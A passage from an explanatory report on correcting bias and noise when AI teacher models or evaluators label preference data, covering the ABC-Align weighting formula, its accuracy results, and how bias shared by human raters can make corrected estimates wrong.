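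$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n},$$

where $B$ is the size of the teacher's bias in the training step, $n$ is the number of human labels in that step, and $S$ is the part of their noise that the teacher's labels can't cancel. If $S/n$ is 0.01, a bias of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.5 and a bias of 0.3 gives 0.9. ABC-Align estimates the best weights as training proceeds.

In the hardest test, only 1% of pairs kept their original preference labels. The teacher's labels were randomly wrong 20% of the time, so this test involved noise, not bias. ABC-Align was 77% accurate, compared with 70% for a method that removes all the bias and 64% for training on the 1% alone. Frankel and colleagues also used a small reward model as the teacher, whose disagreements with people were concentrated on length and formatting. ABC-Align again did better than the alternatives when this teacher agreed with people 66% to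 82% of the time.

### When the human raters share a bias

All these corrections assume that the human labels are correct. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers reported errors in only 2.2% of the assertive answers, while experts found them in 24.6%. Suppose an evaluator flags exactly the answers in which the experts found errors, including all those the crowdworkers caught. Measured against the crowdworkers' labels, it has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of about 0.23, so the formula changes its accurate estimate of 24.6% to 2.2%. More labels from the same crowdworkers would shrink the margin of error around this wrong figure.

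Feuer and colleagues guarantee a limit on how far a bias can move an evaluator's scores, but only if the bias is measured first. They define the shift relative to the scores the same evaluator would have given without the bias, and those scores may also be wrong. Measuring a bias that people share requires an outside check, but the check can be small. If experts had checked even a few dozen assertive answers, the results would have shown the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.
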